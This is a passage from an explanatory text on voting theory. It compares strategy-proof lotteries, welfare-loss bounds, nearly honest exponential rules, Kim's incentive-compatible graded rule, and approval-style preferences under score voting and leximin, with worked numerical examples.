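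Electing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter does worse than ignoring the ballots, because B is nobody's favourite. A majority vote between two randomly drawn candidates achieves 93% of the highest possible total utility, but only 70% of the highest possible utility for the worst-off voter.

*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2018) studies what share of the highest possible sum of utilities a lottery can guarantee, whatever the voters' utilities are on the same scale from 0 to 1. It gives results for three options and large electorates.

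| Strategy-proof lottery, three options | Guaranteed share of the best sum |
|---|---|
| Any option at random | 33% |
| Random voter's favourite | 50% |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 50% |
| Best lottery that uses one voter's ranking | 61% |
| Best lottery that uses rankings | between 61.6% and 64.1% |
| Best lottery that uses one voter's grades | between 66% and 75% |

Grades therefore help, even when the lottery reads only one ballot. The lottery that guarantees 66% uses a method by Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz 71% of the time and elects a random voter's favourite the rest of the time. Their method draws a voter and reads the grade a that this voter gives to their middle option. It then elects

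- the favourite with probability (4 − a²)/6
- the middle option with probability (1 + 2a)/6
- the last choice with probability (1 − a)²/6.

As the voter raises the grade a, the middle option's chance rises at a steady rate of 1/3, while the favourite's chance falls at a rate of a/3. Raising the grade helps the voter only while a is below the middle option's true utility, so the voter does best to set a equal to that utility. A voter whose true utility for the middle option is 0.5 expects 0.79 from an honest grade and 0.75 from a grade of either 0 or 1. Under score voting in a large electorate, every extra tenth of a point changes the voter's expected utility by the same amount, but here each one lowers the favourite's chance by more than the last.

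No strategy-proof rule, even a randomized one, can guarantee 94% of the highest possible sum of voters' values. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove this with three voters and options X, Y and Z. Voter 1 values them at 0.7, 1 and 0, voter 2 at 0.8, 1 and 0, and voter 3 at 0.8, 0 and 1. X has the highest sum, 2.3 to Y's 2.0, so a rule that guarantees 94% must elect X at least 54% of the time. Voter 1's expected value is then at most 0.838. If voter 1 instead grades X at almost 0, Y has the highest reported sum. The rule must then elect Y often enough that voter 1's expected value is at least 0.88, so voter 1 gains by lying.

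### Why many options make it worse

The guarantee shrinks as the number of options grows. Suppose there are 1,001 options, one of them a compromise. A thousand voters each love a different one of the other options and care for nothing else. Another hundred voters each love ten of the others, with no overlap between their lists, and like the compromise almost as much. The compromise has a sum of about 100, and no other option has much more than 2.

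A lottery that draws one voter has a 1 in 11 chance of drawing one of the hundred. That voter ranks the compromise eleventh, and a strategy-proof lottery that treats options alike cannot give it a better chance than any of the ten options above it. Its chance is therefore at most 1 in 11 even when one of the hundred is drawn, and less than 1% overall. A random pair of options includes it even less often. The expected sum is about 3% of the best sum.

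Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen generalize this example. With m options, no strategy-proof lottery that uses only rankings, or only one voter's grades, can guarantee a share above about m^(−2/3), up to a constant factor. Their own lottery guarantees 0.37 × m^(−3/4), which beats a blind draw's 1/m only with more than about 50 options. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2013) gives a lottery that reaches the m^(−2/3) limit, up to a constant factor. It draws a voter at random, then with equal probability elects that voter's favourite or a random pick from their top m^(1/3) options.

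These limits leave open whether a lottery that combines many voters' grades could do much better. Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018), in *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, give a discouraging answer for a different scale, on which each voter's utilities add up to 1. They report the best possible sum divided by the sum the rule achieves, in the worst case, for m options and n voters:

- about m × n for strategy-proof rules without chance
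- at least in proportion to m for strategy-proof lotteries that are unanimous, meaning that they always elect an option everyone puts first
- at least in proportion to √m for all strategy-proof lotteries.

The figure for rules without chance follows from Gibbard's theorem. A dictator who likes all options about equally gives the winner a utility of only 1/m, while all the other voters may give one of the losing options a utility of 1. With 100 voters and five options, the best option's total utility can be nearly 500 times that of the dictator's choice.

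Grades bring very little in the worst case, because lotteries that use only rankings already achieve √(m log m), which is close to √m. Ranked rules would not do much better if voters were honest, since even those that ignore incentives have a worst case of order √m, according to *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026). In the worst case, requiring honest grading to be in every voter's interest therefore loses about as much welfare as not collecting grades at all.

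### Nearly honest rules

Bhaskar and Ghosh get far better results by relaxing the honesty requirement slightly. Under their rule, a voter can gain only a small chosen amount by lying, and the sum is close to the best possible.

Suppose a rule elects each of four options with probability proportional to e^(0.005 × T), where T is the option's total score. One false ballot changes any total by at most one point, so lying can raise a voter's expected utility by at most about 0.01. The winner's expected total is at most 277 points below the best total, however many people vote. With 100,000 voters the best total is at least 25,000, so the loss is at most about 1%. With three voters, the same rule would choose almost at random.

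Even if the gain is small, a selfish voter under this rule should still raise the grade of every option worth more than the winner's expected utility and lower the rest. Smith derived the same cut-off for score voting with a poll. Such a rule produces honest ballots only if voters dislike lying at least slightly, or don't bother to work out a better ballot. French voters' use of middle grades suggests that many voters would meet one of these conditions.

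Bhaskar and Ghosh also study score voting when the organiser lets people manipulate it. The price of anarchy is unbounded in general, because of equilibria like the unanimous vote for D, but it is close to 1 for equilibria that voters reach through natural dynamics, adjusting their ballots step by step.

In the running example, all voters start with sincere ballots. Voter 1 then gives a 1 to A alone, and A wins. Voter 2 responds by giving a 1 to B and C and a 0 to A and D, and B wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Voter 3 then gives a 1 to D and B, and B wins by 2 to 1. Nobody can gain by changing their ballot again, and the winner is the option with the best sum.

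Score voting is safer in a committee whose members revise their grades one at a time than in an electorate that reacts all at once to the same poll. In the earlier example, 55 voters slightly preferred X to Y, 45 strongly preferred Y, and Y led by 35 points on sincere ballots. No single voter could change the winner, so voters who change their grades only when doing so changes the winner would keep their sincere grades, and Y would win. The total fell by 37% because all 100 voters reacted to the same poll at once.

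### Voters who know only what is typical

Under a strategy-proof rule, honesty is best even for a voter who knows every other ballot. Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, requires only that honesty be best for voters who expect everyone else to be honest and know nothing about others' preferences except how they are distributed. Economists call such a rule incentive-compatible. Kim also assumes that no option is special in advance, so every ranking is equally likely.

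Many ranked rules pass this weaker test. A voter who sees all options as equally likely to do well on the other ballots has no reason to rank them out of order. Kim shows that the ranked rules Apesteguia and colleagues derived for the highest sum and the highest minimum therefore need no assumption of honesty in this setting. Score voting still fails, because uninformed voters gain on average by exaggerating their grades.

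Kim's graded rule uses some of the information in voters' grades without giving them a reason to exaggerate. With three options, each voter ranks them and says whether their middle option is "high" or "low". The favourite gets 1 point, the last choice gets 0, and the middle option gets the average utility of middle options in its category. If there are two voters and these utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cutoff between the categories is 0.71, so a high middle option gets 0.85 points and a low one gets 0.35.

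Voters do best to answer honestly because of where the line between "high" and "low" is drawn. Saying "high" makes a voter's middle option more likely to win, and makes both the favourite and the last choice less likely to win. The gain and the loss are equal when the middle option is worth exactly 0.71. Voters who value theirs more than that do best to say "high", and the others do best to say "low".

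In this two-voter case the expected sum of utilities is 117/72, compared with 114/72 for the Borda count, which is the best ranked rule here. Score voting with honest ballots would give 118/72, so the two-category rule closes three quarters of the gap between the Borda count and honest score voting. Kim proves that with at least five voters whose preferences follow the same distribution, an incentive-compatible graded rule of this type always beats every ranked rule.

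The gain is small, about 2.6% in the example, and it depends on voters knowing little about each other's preferences. Kim shows that if everyone knows two of the three options are popular, a voter under the Borda count who favours the third, but likes their second choice almost as much, does better to rank the second choice first. A poll could give voters this knowledge. The organiser also has to know the distribution of preferences to draw the line in the right place.

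### Yes-or-no preferences

If voters see each option as simply good or bad, as they might with meeting times they can or can't attend, score voting makes honesty the best strategy without lowering total welfare. Every utility is 1 or 0, so with honest ballots the winner is the option that the most people find good. Approving a bad option can only help a bad option win, and withholding approval from a good one can only hurt a good one, so an honest ballot is best however others vote. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that voters might have any preferences.

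If the group must pick one option, leximin gives the same result as score voting, since the option with the fewest 0s also has the most 1s. The two differ when the group can divide its time among several options or draw lots with unequal chances. Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong studied this case, measuring a voter's utility by the share of time, or the probability, given to options the voter finds good.

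Suppose one voter likes X and Y, another likes only Y, and a third likes only Z. Score voting chooses Y all the time, which gives the first two voters a utility of 1 and the third 0. Leximin divides the time equally between Y and Z, so everyone gets 1/2. But if the first voter claims to like only X, leximin gives each option a third of the time. The first voter, who likes both X and Y, then gets 2/3, and the other two fall to 1/3. Under score voting, the same lie would produce a three-way tie and lower the first voter's utility from 1 to 2/3.

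Unlike exaggeration under the Rawlsian rule with finely graded ballots, this lie is not safe. Suppose there is also a fourth option W, the second voter likes both Y and W, and a fourth voter likes Z and W. If the first voter is honest, they get 1/2, because leximin again divides the time between Y and Z. If they claim to like only X, leximin replaces Y with W, which more of the other voters like, and the first voter gets only the 1/3 of the time that goes to X.

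An organiser can also remove the first voter's gain by keeping people out of options they did not approve. If the time slots are gym sessions and the first voter may attend only X, lying gives that voter 1/3 instead of 1/2. Where exclusion is impossible, as with music in a shared room, the organiser has to choose between score voting, which is strategy-proof but can leave a minority with nothing, and leximin, which protects the minority but gives people a reason to hide what they like.
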